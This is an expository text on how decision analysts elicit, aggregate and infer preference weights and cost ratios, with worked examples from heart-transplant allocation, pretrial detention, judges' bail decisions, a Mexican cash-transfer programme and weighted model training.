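People mostly don't adjust their weights when the range of a feature changes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, had 24 psychology students weight the features of flats and of sites for natural gas plants, then do it again after the range of one feature had changed. For the flats, the worst number of break-ins changed from 20 to 15 or from 15 to 20. The instructions told the students to take ranges into account, but four couldn't follow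 the procedure and the other 20 failed to adjust their weights properly. In a second experiment, the researchers doubled the range of one of two features of a car and asked whether the weights should change. Most students said no. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to revise a weight because a few options have been added or removed.

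How far people fall short of the right adjustment depends on how they are asked for their weights. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods. On an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the right amount, direct ratings of importance scored 0.12 and swing weights 0.62. Trade-off questions, in which people say how much of one thing they would give up for a stated amount of another, scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Von Nitzsch and Weber, in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found too little adjustment with both methods they tried, with an average of 0.34 on the same index.

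The error can change a decision. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the example of a buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars left on the list cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. The Accord is the dearest and is best on everything else, while the Cavalier is the cheapest and is worst or joint worst on everything else. Analysts commonly stretch each feature so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 10, which turns a $200 difference into the full ten points. With the weights that Monat lists for different degrees of adjustment, the totals are:

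| Weight on price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (no adjustment) | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.51 (typical of swing weighting) | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.18 (full adjustment) | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Even with the adjustment people typically make in swing weighting, the buyer ends up with the Cavalier. Monat proposes keeping the weights as stated and setting the ends of each scale from the buyer's experience, so that a small difference in price still counts as small. This fits the way people seem to think about importance, but the method works only if the buyer had those extremes in mind when stating the weight, which an analyst can't easily check. Naming the amounts in the question seems safer to me than guessing them afterwards.

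Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the objectives. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found that when an analyst splits an objective into several detailed parts, the parts together tend to get more weight than the undivided objective. Jacobi and Hobbs, in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain this by supposing that people start from equal weights and don't move far enough away from them.

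Suppose someone's real weights are 60% for cost and 40% for health, but they start from equal weights and adjust only halfway towards the real ones. If the form lists just cost and health, they give 55% and 45%. If the analyst divides health into survival, pain and mobility, they start from 25% for each of the four items and end up with 42.5% for cost and 57.5% for health. Health now outweighs cost only because the form splits it into three items. Jacobi and Hobbs use their model to estimate, from the stated weights, what the person would have given without this bias.

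That correction assumes that everyone errs in the same direction, which is doubtful. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) objected that the earlier experiments drew conclusions about individuals from group averages. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports a later experiment in which dividing an objective sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it. To check whether the layout affects a particular person's weights, an analyst can ask that person twice, first with the objective whole and then with it divided.

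Different methods can also give different weights. Fischer found that people put more weight on the most important objective when they answered trade-off questions than when they gave direct ratings or swing weights. Saaty's consistency check would not detect these differences, because it only compares answers within one method.

### What people want from heart transplants

The most complete recent example of adaptive questioning concerns donor hearts in the United States. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) wanted to learn what people value in an allocation system and then design a policy to provide it. Earlier surveys had mostly asked which patient, or which kind of patient, should come first. The researchers thought these questions confused means with ends.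 Someone who wants nearby patients to have priority may care about the cost of flights or about hearts failing on long journeys, and has to guess how that rule would affect thousands of people on the waiting list.

They asked about results for the whole system instead. In one question, option B gained 10.4 years of life per donor heart and option A gained 9.7. Of the patients who had not received a heart, 67.4% survived a year on the list under B and 53.5% under A. But A gave more patients a transplant within a year (77.1% against 75.2%), and more patients from disadvantaged communities got one (62.6% against 57.2%). B was slightly better for patients whose blood type or antibodies make them hard to match, and its hearts travelled 805 miles on average, compared with 854 under A. Participants could pick A or B, or say that it was too close to call.

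The researchers assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of these six objectives, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They made this assumption because, if an analyst knows only that people prefer more of each good thing, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

Each answer rules out some weights. To take a case with only two objectives, let w be the weight on life years and 1 − w the weight on waitlist survival. Suppose option A is better by 0.2 on life years and worse by 0.3 on survival, and the person picks A. Then

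0.2w ≥ 0.3(1 − w),

so w is at least 0.6. The next pair should be one that someone with a weight near the middle of the remaining range would find hard. If A is now better by 0.1 on life years and worse by 0.4 on survival, a person with w = 0.8 would be indifferent. Choosing B shows that w is at most 0.8, and two answers have narrowed it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

With six objectives, the possible weights fill a five-dimensional region, and each answer rules out part of it. The program finds a central point of the remaining region, then creates two options that a person with those weights would value equally and that differ in the direction where the weights are least certain. It allows a small margin for careless answers. This works quickly at first but can stall, so after 30 questions the program switches to a list of millions of imaginary outcomes, constructed so that a person's favourite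 has the same proportions as their weights. The person ranks a small sample, and the program uses the ranking to discard many other outcomes that could not be the favourite. In simulations with noisy answers, the combined procedure's error was 30% lower than that of a competing method that needed about as many questions.

Twenty-six people completed the survey, answering 39.8 questions on average (the range was 17 to 74). Their mean weights were:

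| Objective | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waitlist | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within one year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance travelled by the heart | 0.04 | 0.04 |

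The participants came from academic communities, and 14 of them had doctorates. Another 22 people, nearly half of everyone who started, gave up after about eight questions on average, and the researchers dropped their answers. They may have been bored, or they may have found the trade-offs impossible or objectionable. In the second case, the results leave out the people whose values fit the method least well.

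The researchers then tested the weights on ten more questions per participant. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% without the cases that participants had called too close. The figure rises to 91.2% if predictions that miss by at most 0.1 in utility count as correct. Some of the misses must come from inconsistent answers and some from values that a weighted sum can't represent, but ten questions per person are too few to tell the two apart.

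Zilberstein and colleagues tried to separate them with language models. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing. The researchers gave three models those explanations, each person's earlier answers and, in some versions, the fitted weights. The weighted sum predicted 82.3% of this group's 130 test answers, and the best language model configuration predicted 79.2%, a difference of four answers. This gives some support to the weighted sum, but two of the three models were small, and a stronger model might find patterns in the explanations that these missed.

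Finally, the researchers built a policy. They worked out the best possible allocation for January to March 2019 with full hindsight, trained a neural network to imitate it without hindsight, and ran the network on simulated allocations from April to December. Measured by the participants' average utility, the current US policy achieved 0.66 of what was possible with perfect hindsight, and the new policy achieved 0.95. Life years gained per heart rose from 4.53 to 10.10, and the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients rose from 58.8% to 66.2%. Hearts travelled further, 731 miles instead of 610.

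The researchers compared the two policies on the same utility they had trained the new policy to maximise, and nobody designed the current policy to maximise it. A score of 0.95 therefore shows that the optimisation worked, not that people would prefer the new policy if they saw both sets of results. It would be easy to ask them. The elicited weights also account for less of the improvement than that score suggests, because a simple rule that gives each heart to whoever would gain the most years of life scored 0.92 without any survey. The weights mainly added fairness, since the simple rule transplanted only 60.8% of socio-economically disadvantaged patients and did worse than the current policy for patients who are hard to match.

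The sample question offered a difference of 14 percentage points in waitlist survival, but the simulated policies ranged only from 87.3% to 87.6%. So although people gave that objective the second-largest weight, it hardly affected which policy won. The researchers chose hypothetical outcomes so that the weights would still apply if better policies became possible. The drawback is that participants spent part of their effort on trade-offs that nobody currently faces.

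### From answers to a threshold for jail

Elicited weights can also supply the ratio of harms needed to set a decision threshold. US courts may jail people before trial if the danger they pose outweighs their interest in liberty, but the law doesn't specify how much danger is enough. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, law professors Stevenson and Mayson asked people how long a stay in jail would do someone as much harm as various crimes. The median answers were one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery, and a month for an aggravated assault.

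Respondents had to imagine both harms happening to themselves, so they couldn't discount the jail time because it would happen to someone else. The answers varied little with race, gender or class. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, the two professors' summary for the news site The Appeal, adds that nearly a third of the sample had been in jail or had a loved one who had, and that this group's median answers were almost the same as everyone else's.

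Let J be the harm of a period in jail and M the harm of the crime it would prevent. Detention harms everyone detained, including those who would have committed the crime, so it prevents more harm than it causes only when

p × M > J, or p > J/M.

This is the earlier threshold formula with C_FP = J and C_FN = M − J, because correctly detaining someone prevents harm to the victim but still harms the detainee. For a month in jail and an aggravated assault, J equals M, so detention would be justified only if the assault were certain. If harm grows in proportion to time, two weeks in jail would require a probability of about 50%, the figure in The Appeal. But the first days may well be the worst, in which case two weeks do more than half the harm of a month and the threshold is higher.

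Stevenson and Mayson compare this with data on a widely used risk assessment tool. In the highest-risk group, 2.5% of people were rearrested for a violent offence within a month, so courts would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence. Rearrest misses crimes that the police don't solve, but even if the true rate were four times as high, it would be only 10%. The survey leaves out effects on families and neighbourhoods, which Stevenson and Mayson expect from both jail and crime.

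One could reject the premise that an accused person's suffering counts as much as a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson think courts do discount it in practice, and that this is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. To justify a month's detention at a risk of 2.5%, a court would have to count the harm to the detainee at less than a fortieth of the survey's value. The conclusion holds even if a month in jail is only half as bad as an assault.

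### How precise the weights need to be

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) argued that rough weights are often good enough. He reviewed five comparisons between human judges and weighted sums. In one, 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while an equally weighted sum of the ten measures had a correlation of 0.60. Regression weights estimated from part of the data gave 0.57 on the rest, and the best possible weights, chosen with hindsight, gave 0.69. Random weights averaged 0.51, provided that each measure counted in the right direction.

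Decision analysts call this a flat maximum because changing the weights makes little difference over a wide area around the best ones. Suppose X and Y are uncorrelated measures on the same standard scale. One person scores options by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y. Their weight ratios differ by a factor of four, but their scores have a correlation of 0.80.

The result has conditions. The measures must be on a standard scale, since adding raw test scores in the hundreds to grade averages between 3 and 4 would leave the grades with almost no influence. Someone also has to know which direction is good for each measure. And the measures must not be negatively correlated. If r is the correlation between X and Y, the correlation between the two people's scores is

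(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

This is 0.93 at r = 0.5, but it falls to 0.50 at r = −0.5 and to zero at r = −0.8. Equal weights are therefore least reliable when having more of one good thing means having less of another. That is common in decisions for which people need value weights, because once an analyst has removed every option that is worse than another in every respect, the remaining options involve trade-offs.

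Dawes illustrates the argument with a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over police ammunition. The police wanted a bullet that would stop people more reliably, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Policymakers told the researchers Hammond and Adelman that they cared about stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The researchers had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three, and the city adopted it.

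Almost any weights would have favoured that bullet over the old one, but the weights did affect the choice among the eight bullets that no other bullet beat on every criterion. The two kinds of risk were also almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights on the three criteria in effect gave harm twice as much weight as stopping power. This is the splitting problem again, and equal weights don't prevent it because someone still has to choose the criteria.

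Dawes was also predicting things that researchers could check, such as grades. With enough data, a regression can improve on equal weights, as in the comparison with 861 psychiatric patients (0.46 against 0.34). But no amount of data about grades can show whether a university should care more about ability or about giving people a chance. The test for value weights is whether all the plausible weights lead to the same decision, as it was for the earlier committee divided over cost ratios. The jail threshold passes that test easily. The man's choice between recurrence and incontinence may not, if his answers put the ratio somewhere between 2 and 4.

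### Combining different people's answers

A patient deciding about his own operation needs only his own weights, but an allocation system serves everyone. Someone therefore has to combine people's weights, usually by taking the mean. Zilberstein and colleagues took the mean and noted that a policy that maximises utility under the average weights also maximises the sum of everyone's utilities.

That sum depends on a convention, since each person's scale is arbitrary. Suppose one person puts all the weight on life years and another splits it equally between life years and fairness. If each person's weights add up to 1, the average weight on life years is three times the average weight on fairness. The researchers instead scaled each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, which makes the ratio about 2.4 to 1. Neither convention is more correct, and a committee that averages weights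 has chosen one, perhaps without noticing.

An average can also fail to represent anyone's view. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen noted that averages tend towards equal weights, which can make a group with strong and opposite views look moderate. In the heart study, the mean weight for patients who are hard to match was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Weights can't be negative, so a spread that wide means a few participants cared about these patients a great deal and most cared very little.

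Suppose three people put weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on life years and the rest on fairness. Policy P scores 1 on life years and 0.2 on fairness, while policy Q scores 0.65 on both. The average weight on life years is 0.6, so P wins with a score of 0.68 to Q's 0.65, even though the third person's own weights give P only 0.28. A rule that protects whoever is worst off would choose Q, which all three rate at 0.65, but this rule also depends on their scales being comparable. A majority vote doesn't depend on that and would choose P.

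Stevenson and Mayson used the median, which a few extreme answers can't move far, but which gives a large minority no more influence than a small one. Zilberstein and colleagues mention other rules that aim at fairness or leave people no reason to exaggerate. People may exaggerate if they know their answers will be averaged. For example, someone who wants a weight of 0.3 and expects others to say 0.1 can bring the average closer to 0.3 by claiming 0.9.

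Before choosing any of these rules, an analyst can run the decision separately with each person's weights. If the results differ, the analyst can show which policy each person would prefer and by how much. The people responsible for the decision can then debate these differences instead of an average.

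## Inferring weights from past choices

Someone who has made hundreds of similar decisions has given some evidence about their weights. If a doctor refers patients to hospital at a 15% risk of serious illness and sends others home at 5%, an analyst can estimate how bad she thinks a missed illness is. Economists call this method revealed preference. It avoids hypothetical questions, but the analyst must make assumptions about what the doctor believed when she chose.

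### Recovering a cost ratio

Suppose the analyst has the doctor's records, which show each patient's risk and whether she referred them. People rarely follow a threshold exactly, so the analyst fits the S-shaped logistic curve that researchers also use for discrete choice experiments. If p is the risk, the probability of a referral is

1 / (1 + e^−(a + bp)).

The probability of referral equals one half when the patient's risk p is −a/b. With a = −2 and b = 10, the doctor refers 27% of patients whose risk is 10%, half of those at 20%, and 73% of those at 30%, so her threshold is 0.2. A threshold p* corresponds to a cost ratio of (1 − p*)/p*, so hers is 0.8/0.2, or 4:1.

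The analyst can infer only this ratio from her choices. In terms of her costs, a is −C_FP/s and b is (C_FN + C_FP)/s, where s measures how erratic her choices are. Costs of 8 and 2 with s = 1 produce the same curve as costs of 80 and 20 with s = 10. The analyst also needs records of patients on both sides of the even point. If she refers everyone and no patient has a risk below 5%, the analyst learns only that her ratio is at least 19:1.

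In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) recovered language models' cost ratios this way and checked how often the models' decisions matched the threshold that the ratio implied. The same check is useful for people, because a doctor whose decisions rarely fit any single threshold may be applying different weights to different patients.

### Sequences of actions

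A driver who leaves a clear road for a congested one may do it because the congested road leads to a motorway. To infer the driver's weights, an analyst has to consider where each turn leads. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers weights from sequences of actions in this way. The analyst specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. The method then searches for a reward function that would make the observed sequences good choices. This function gives the utility of each step.

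Let Q(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in situation s, plus the discounted value of everything expected to follow. A common assumption is that the probability of choosing a is

e^(Q(s, a)/σ) / the sum of e^(Q(s, a′)/σ) over all available actions a′.

Here σ measures how random the choices are. With two actions, this reduces to the logistic curve again. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists had reached the same formula separately. Economists usually attribute the apparent randomness to reasons that the person knows and the analyst doesn't. IRL researchers often model it as a preference for varying one's actions.

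The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and hills. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. As a simple example of such an estimate, suppose cyclists split evenly between a flat route that takes 30 minutes and a hilly one that takes 24. If the routes are otherwise alike, avoiding the hills is worth six minutes to them.

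Knowing the weights also helps predict what people will do when conditions change. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that there is little evidence of what Danes would buy if the tax were low, so a model that only copied past purchases couldn't predict the effects of a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues that estimated car owners' preferences and then simulated other taxes. It found that taxing new cars less and petrol more could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

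### Mistaken beliefs and unusual values

Suppose a doctor is evenly split over whether to refer patients whose true risk of illness is 10%, but she believes their risk is 30%. An analyst who uses the true risk would infer that she considers a missed illness 9 times as bad as a needless referral (0.9/0.1). She actually considers it about 2.3 times as bad (0.7/0.3). A colleague who estimates the risk correctly and does consider a missed illness 9 times as bad would treat these patients the same way.

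If a hospital gives both doctors accurate risk estimates, the colleague will keep referring patients above 10%, and the first doctor should start referring only those above 30%. If the hospital instead programs the inferred 9:1 ratio into its software, the software will refer patients at 15% risk whom the first doctor would have sent home if she had known their risk.

Because the doctor's error always goes in the same direction, it may do more harm than random errors in the probabilities would. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated cost ratios for language models and found that adding noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median ratio by at most 2.5%.

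People can also know things that the analyst doesn't. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines bail cases in Harris County, Texas, that seemed alike in the data but ended differently. The judges' written reasons showed that some forms contained errors, some defendants had records in other counties, and some judges had relied on details that never entered the database. For example, the records might describe two assaults identically when one was much more violent. An analyst who saw only those records might conclude that the judge's weights were inconsistent.

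A person may also neglect something they care about because they aren't paying attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations. The robot's designers ask the person to demonstrate the task again while attending to the features that the first demonstrations left unclear. They treat the new demonstrations as better evidence about those features and weaker evidence about the rest. A hospital could similarly ask a doctor to review some old cases with the side effects of treatment in mind.

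### Whether behaviour alone can separate them

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an analyst who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They described the person as a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes any biases. The analyst has to work out p and R from the behaviour p(R).

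Any reward function fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour regardless. The doctor's referrals are consistent with at least three strange explanations:

- She wants nothing and refers patients by reflex.
- Her only goal is to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.
- Her only goal is to avoid doing what she does, and she always fails.

If the analyst has no grounds for choosing among the possible reward functions, a machine acting for her could do very badly. Whatever the machine does, its shortfall under at least one of those functions would be at least half the worst possible shortfall.

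When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They showed that this doesn't rule out the strange explanations, because a short program can construct each of them from the behaviour. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its reverse, in which the doctor wants the opposite of what she seems to want and plans as badly as possible, because the reverse needs only two extra minus signs.

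They also argued that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the strange ones, because it has to specify which parts of people's behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include how much of each price was due to bias.

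This last step is less secure, because the sensible explanation could be complicated and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour, just as the true laws of physics may be complicated and still be the simplest account of what physicists observe. If so, preferring simplicity would rule out much more complicated explanations. But it would not rule out the reverse explanation, which is always about as simple as the sensible one.

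The further assumption that people are reasonably good at getting what they want is enough to exclude it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach. It gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An analyst who assumes that the student plans well might conclude that the student likes losing sleep. The researchers tried to learn such biases from data, using simulated agents that moved around a grid and were, for example, overconfident or short-sighted. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the analyst knows its goals in some of the tasks.

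Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network that learned it planned poorly, which reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it. This loss came from the limits of the planners available in 2019, and better ones could make the gain outweigh the loss. Shah and colleagues concluded that researchers should combine data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

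Using tasks with known goals seems the most practical approach for a hospital. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that estimated people's driving skill by assuming they didn't want to hit obstacles. A hospital could ask the doctor to estimate the risk for past patients whose outcomes it knows. If about 10% of the patients she rates at 30% were ill, the hospital has measured her error without assuming anything about her weights.

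A person's biases can help an analyst who knows about them infer what the person values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so the analyst can't infer their preference from their choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, so the analyst can tell which one it is.

### Whether any preferences could explain judges' choices

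Sometimes an analyst can show that a person's beliefs are wrong without first working out their weights. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test for this and applies it to New York City judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A main concern in these decisions is whether the defendant will return to court. The test checks whether any relative weights on mistaken releases and mistaken detentions, combined with accurate beliefs and any private information the judge might have, could explain the judge's decisions.

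If the cost ratio could differ for every kind of defendant, almost any judge's decisions would be consistent with accurate beliefs about risk. Rambachan therefore assumed that the ratio could depend only on certain characteristics, such as race and age, and that others, such as a history of missing court, could affect only the judge's estimate of the risk. Among defendants of the same race and age group, a judge with accurate beliefs should then release those whose risk is below a single threshold and detain those above it.

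The analyst also doesn't know whether detained defendants would have returned to court. The city assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so the analyst can use more lenient judges' cases to estimate the largest share who would have missed it. Suppose that in one low-risk group a strict judge detains 40% of defendants, and 6% of the group are released and miss court. Lenient judges detain only 10% of similar defendants, and 10% are released and miss court. Even if everyone the lenient judges detained would have missed court, the total would be 20% of the group. Subtracting the 6% whom the strict judge released and who missed court leaves at most 14% of the group, or 35% of the defendants that judge detained, who would have missed court if released.

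Suppose the strict judge also releases defendants from a high-risk group of the same race and age, and 45% of them miss court. If she released some of the first group and detained the same number of the second, fewer people would miss court, so no cost ratio can justify her choices. If only 20% of the released defendants missed court, her choices would be consistent with any threshold between 20% and 35%, that is, with treating a missed appearance as 1.9 to 4 times as bad as a needless detention.

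Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013. Each judge heard at least 5,000 cases in the sample, and together they heard 243,118. The researchers trained a model on defendants whom other judges had released and used it to sort the 25 judges' cases into ten levels of risk.

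Between 20% and 32% of the judges failed the test, depending on which characteristics could affect the cost ratio. These figures are corrected for running many tests, but without the correction about half failed. At least 20% also failed when the researchers let judges give separate weights to missed appearances, non-violent crime and violent crime.

The judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk. Their clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest risk levels, and most involved Black defendants. When the researchers looked only at the middle six levels, every judge passed.

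The result depends on which characteristics are assumed to affect the cost ratio. For example, a judge may be lenient towards parents of young children, who might also miss court more often because of childcare. The data don't record family circumstances, so the test could count the judge's sympathy as a prediction mistake. Passing the test is also weak evidence of good judgement, since it shows only that some set of preferences could explain the decisions. Even so, the test assumes less than an earlier study of the same city by Kleinberg and colleagues, which pooled the judges and so had to assume they all used the same weights.

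### The weights implied by a cash-transfer programme

The same problem arises when a government decides whom to help. It may put a group first because it values that group more or because the group benefits more. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, separated these two reasons for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families about 197 pesos a month on average if they went to the doctor and sent their children to school.

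PROGRESA ranked households by a poverty score. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that the government ranked them by

welfare weight × (benefit to the household + a constant),

where the benefit combined effects on household spending, child sickness and school attendance. The constant allowed for any value in making the payment that didn't come from these effects. If two households rank equally and one benefits 25% more, with the constant at zero, its welfare weight must be 20% lower.

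The researchers could estimate the benefits because the programme had started as an experiment. Officials randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. The researchers used a machine-learning method to estimate how the effects varied among 6,642 households with both young and school-age children. They then fitted a logistic model to the ranking to find the weights that best explained it.

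Although the programme ranked indigenous households 47% higher than otherwise similar ones, the ranking implied a welfare weight 11.7% lower for them, because payments raised spending by more in indigenous households. With equal welfare weights, being indigenous would have multiplied a household's priority by about 4.2 instead of 1.47. The ranking gave more weight to poorer and larger households.

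The implied weights don't show that officials cared less about indigenous families. Officials designed the score to identify poor households, before the experiment could show who benefited most. If they thought everyone would benefit equally, they may have believed they were favouring indigenous households. The same problem arose with the doctor. The researchers used the true benefits, but the officials may have expected different ones. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that policymakers who dislike the implied weights can change the policy.

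The researchers also assumed that the government placed no value on effects missing from their analysis. Their estimates for children were too imprecise to be much use. The best estimate implied that the government placed a slightly negative value on preventing a sick day, which is hard to believe because the programme required visits to the doctor.

In 2021 the researchers surveyed 315 people in Mexico about who should get help. Their answers also gave indigenous households a slightly lower weight, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from equal treatment. Respondents valued preventing a child's sick day at about a third of a day's spending. For most household characteristics, the researchers could not rule out that the survey and the policy had the same weights. This does not show that the weights were the same, and people's views in 2021 may differ from those in the 1990s.

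### When inferred weights deserve authority

An accurate description of how people have chosen may be a bad guide to how they should choose. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) estimated that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from how judges treated defendants, after allowing for differences in the risk of misconduct, and they found evidence of racial bias. An analyst could infer a separate cost ratio for each race from these decisions, and software that used those ratios would continue the bias.

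For this reason, an analyst may want to exclude a characteristic from the cost ratio on moral or legal grounds, even if it plainly affected past decisions. Rambachan suggests this as one way to choose which characteristics the ratio may depend on. If race is excluded and no remaining set of preferences explains a judge's choices, the judge can't defend those choices as the result of accurate predictions and permissible values.

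Choices can also reflect habits or limits that have little to do with values. Suppose a clinic has ten hospital places a week and always gives them to the ten patients at highest risk. The risk cut-off might be 10% in a quiet week and 20% in a busy one. The inferred cost ratio would then fall from 9:1 to 4:1, even though the clinic's staff still thought a missed illness was just as bad.

Inferred weights deserve the most authority when the people choosing understood the risks, were free to choose differently and had to live with the results. The cyclists who avoid hills come close to meeting these conditions, at least if they know how long each route takes. Judges and officials choose for other people, so even a judge with perfectly consistent weights has to justify them to those affected.

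A hospital can ask the doctor whether she agrees with the ratio inferred from her referrals, which treats missing one illness as being as bad as making nine unnecessary referrals. If she says that three would be closer, the hospital should check her estimates of risk before it tries to change her weights. Her answer may also be wrong, since people's stated weights vary with how an analyst asks for them. But she can look at the patients with risks between 10% and 25%, who would be referred under a 9:1 ratio but not under 3:1, and decide which of them she would refer.

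## Applying weights during training or after prediction

A hospital that has settled on a cost ratio can apply it during training or after prediction. In the first case, engineers build the ratio into the model's training, so that errors about ill patients count for more. In the second, they train an ordinary model to predict probabilities, and the hospital applies the ratio when it decides whom to treat. If the model could learn the true probabilities, both procedures would lead to the same decisions. Real models don't learn them exactly, so the choice of procedure can affect how good the decisions are.

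### How the two procedures work

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are on past cases. With log loss, the loss on each case is −log p_y, where y is the true class (such as "pneumonia") and p_y is the probability the model gave that class. If an X-ray shows pneumonia, a prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a prediction of 5% has a loss of 3.00. The average loss is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities.

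Weighted training multiplies the loss on each case by the weight of its class, giving −w_y log p_y. Engineers can get a similar effect by copying the important cases in the training data or dropping some of the others. If the true probability of each class is q_y, the output with the lowest expected loss is now

w_y q_y / (the sum of w q over all the classes).

Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The best output is then 0.50 for a true probability of 1%, 0.84 for 5% and 0.99 for 50%. Treating every patient whose output exceeds 0.5 is the same as treating everyone whose true risk exceeds 1%, which is the threshold for a 99:1 ratio. The outputs are no longer probabilities of pneumonia, but anyone who knows the weights can recover those probabilities by dividing each class's output by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example,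 this turns 0.84 back into 0.05.

To apply the weights afterwards, engineers train the model on plain log loss and then put its probabilities through the same formula. With two classes, they can use the 1% threshold. With more, they choose the class with the highest weighted probability. For example, the model might give an X-ray a 3% chance of showing pneumonia, a 37% chance of showing an enlarged heart and a 60% chance of showing nothing wrong. If pneumonia has a weight of 99 and the others have a weight of 1, the weighted figures are 2.97, 0.37 and 0.60, so the system should report pneumonia.

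### A test on X-rays and photographs

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on the hospital's own objective made it do worse by that objective. They trained a neural network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with no finding. They also trained a vision transformer, another type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs.

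In six of the seven tests, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. In the seventh, they weighted each diagnosis by its rarity, a common way to stop a model from neglecting rare diseases. They ran each procedure five times and scored the results on images that the models had not trained on. The scores were the weighted loss and classification utility, which credits each correct answer with the weight of its class.

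| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 5.82% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | 0 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | 0 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 2.25% |
| Each diagnosis by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.73% | 4.00% |
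| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.10% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.94% |

Applying the weights after prediction gave a lower average loss in every test. In every test except infiltration, the worst of its five runs beat the best run of weighted training. Each figure comes from the point in training where the model did best on the test images, which could make either procedure look better than it is. But for pneumonia, applying the weights after prediction did better throughout training.

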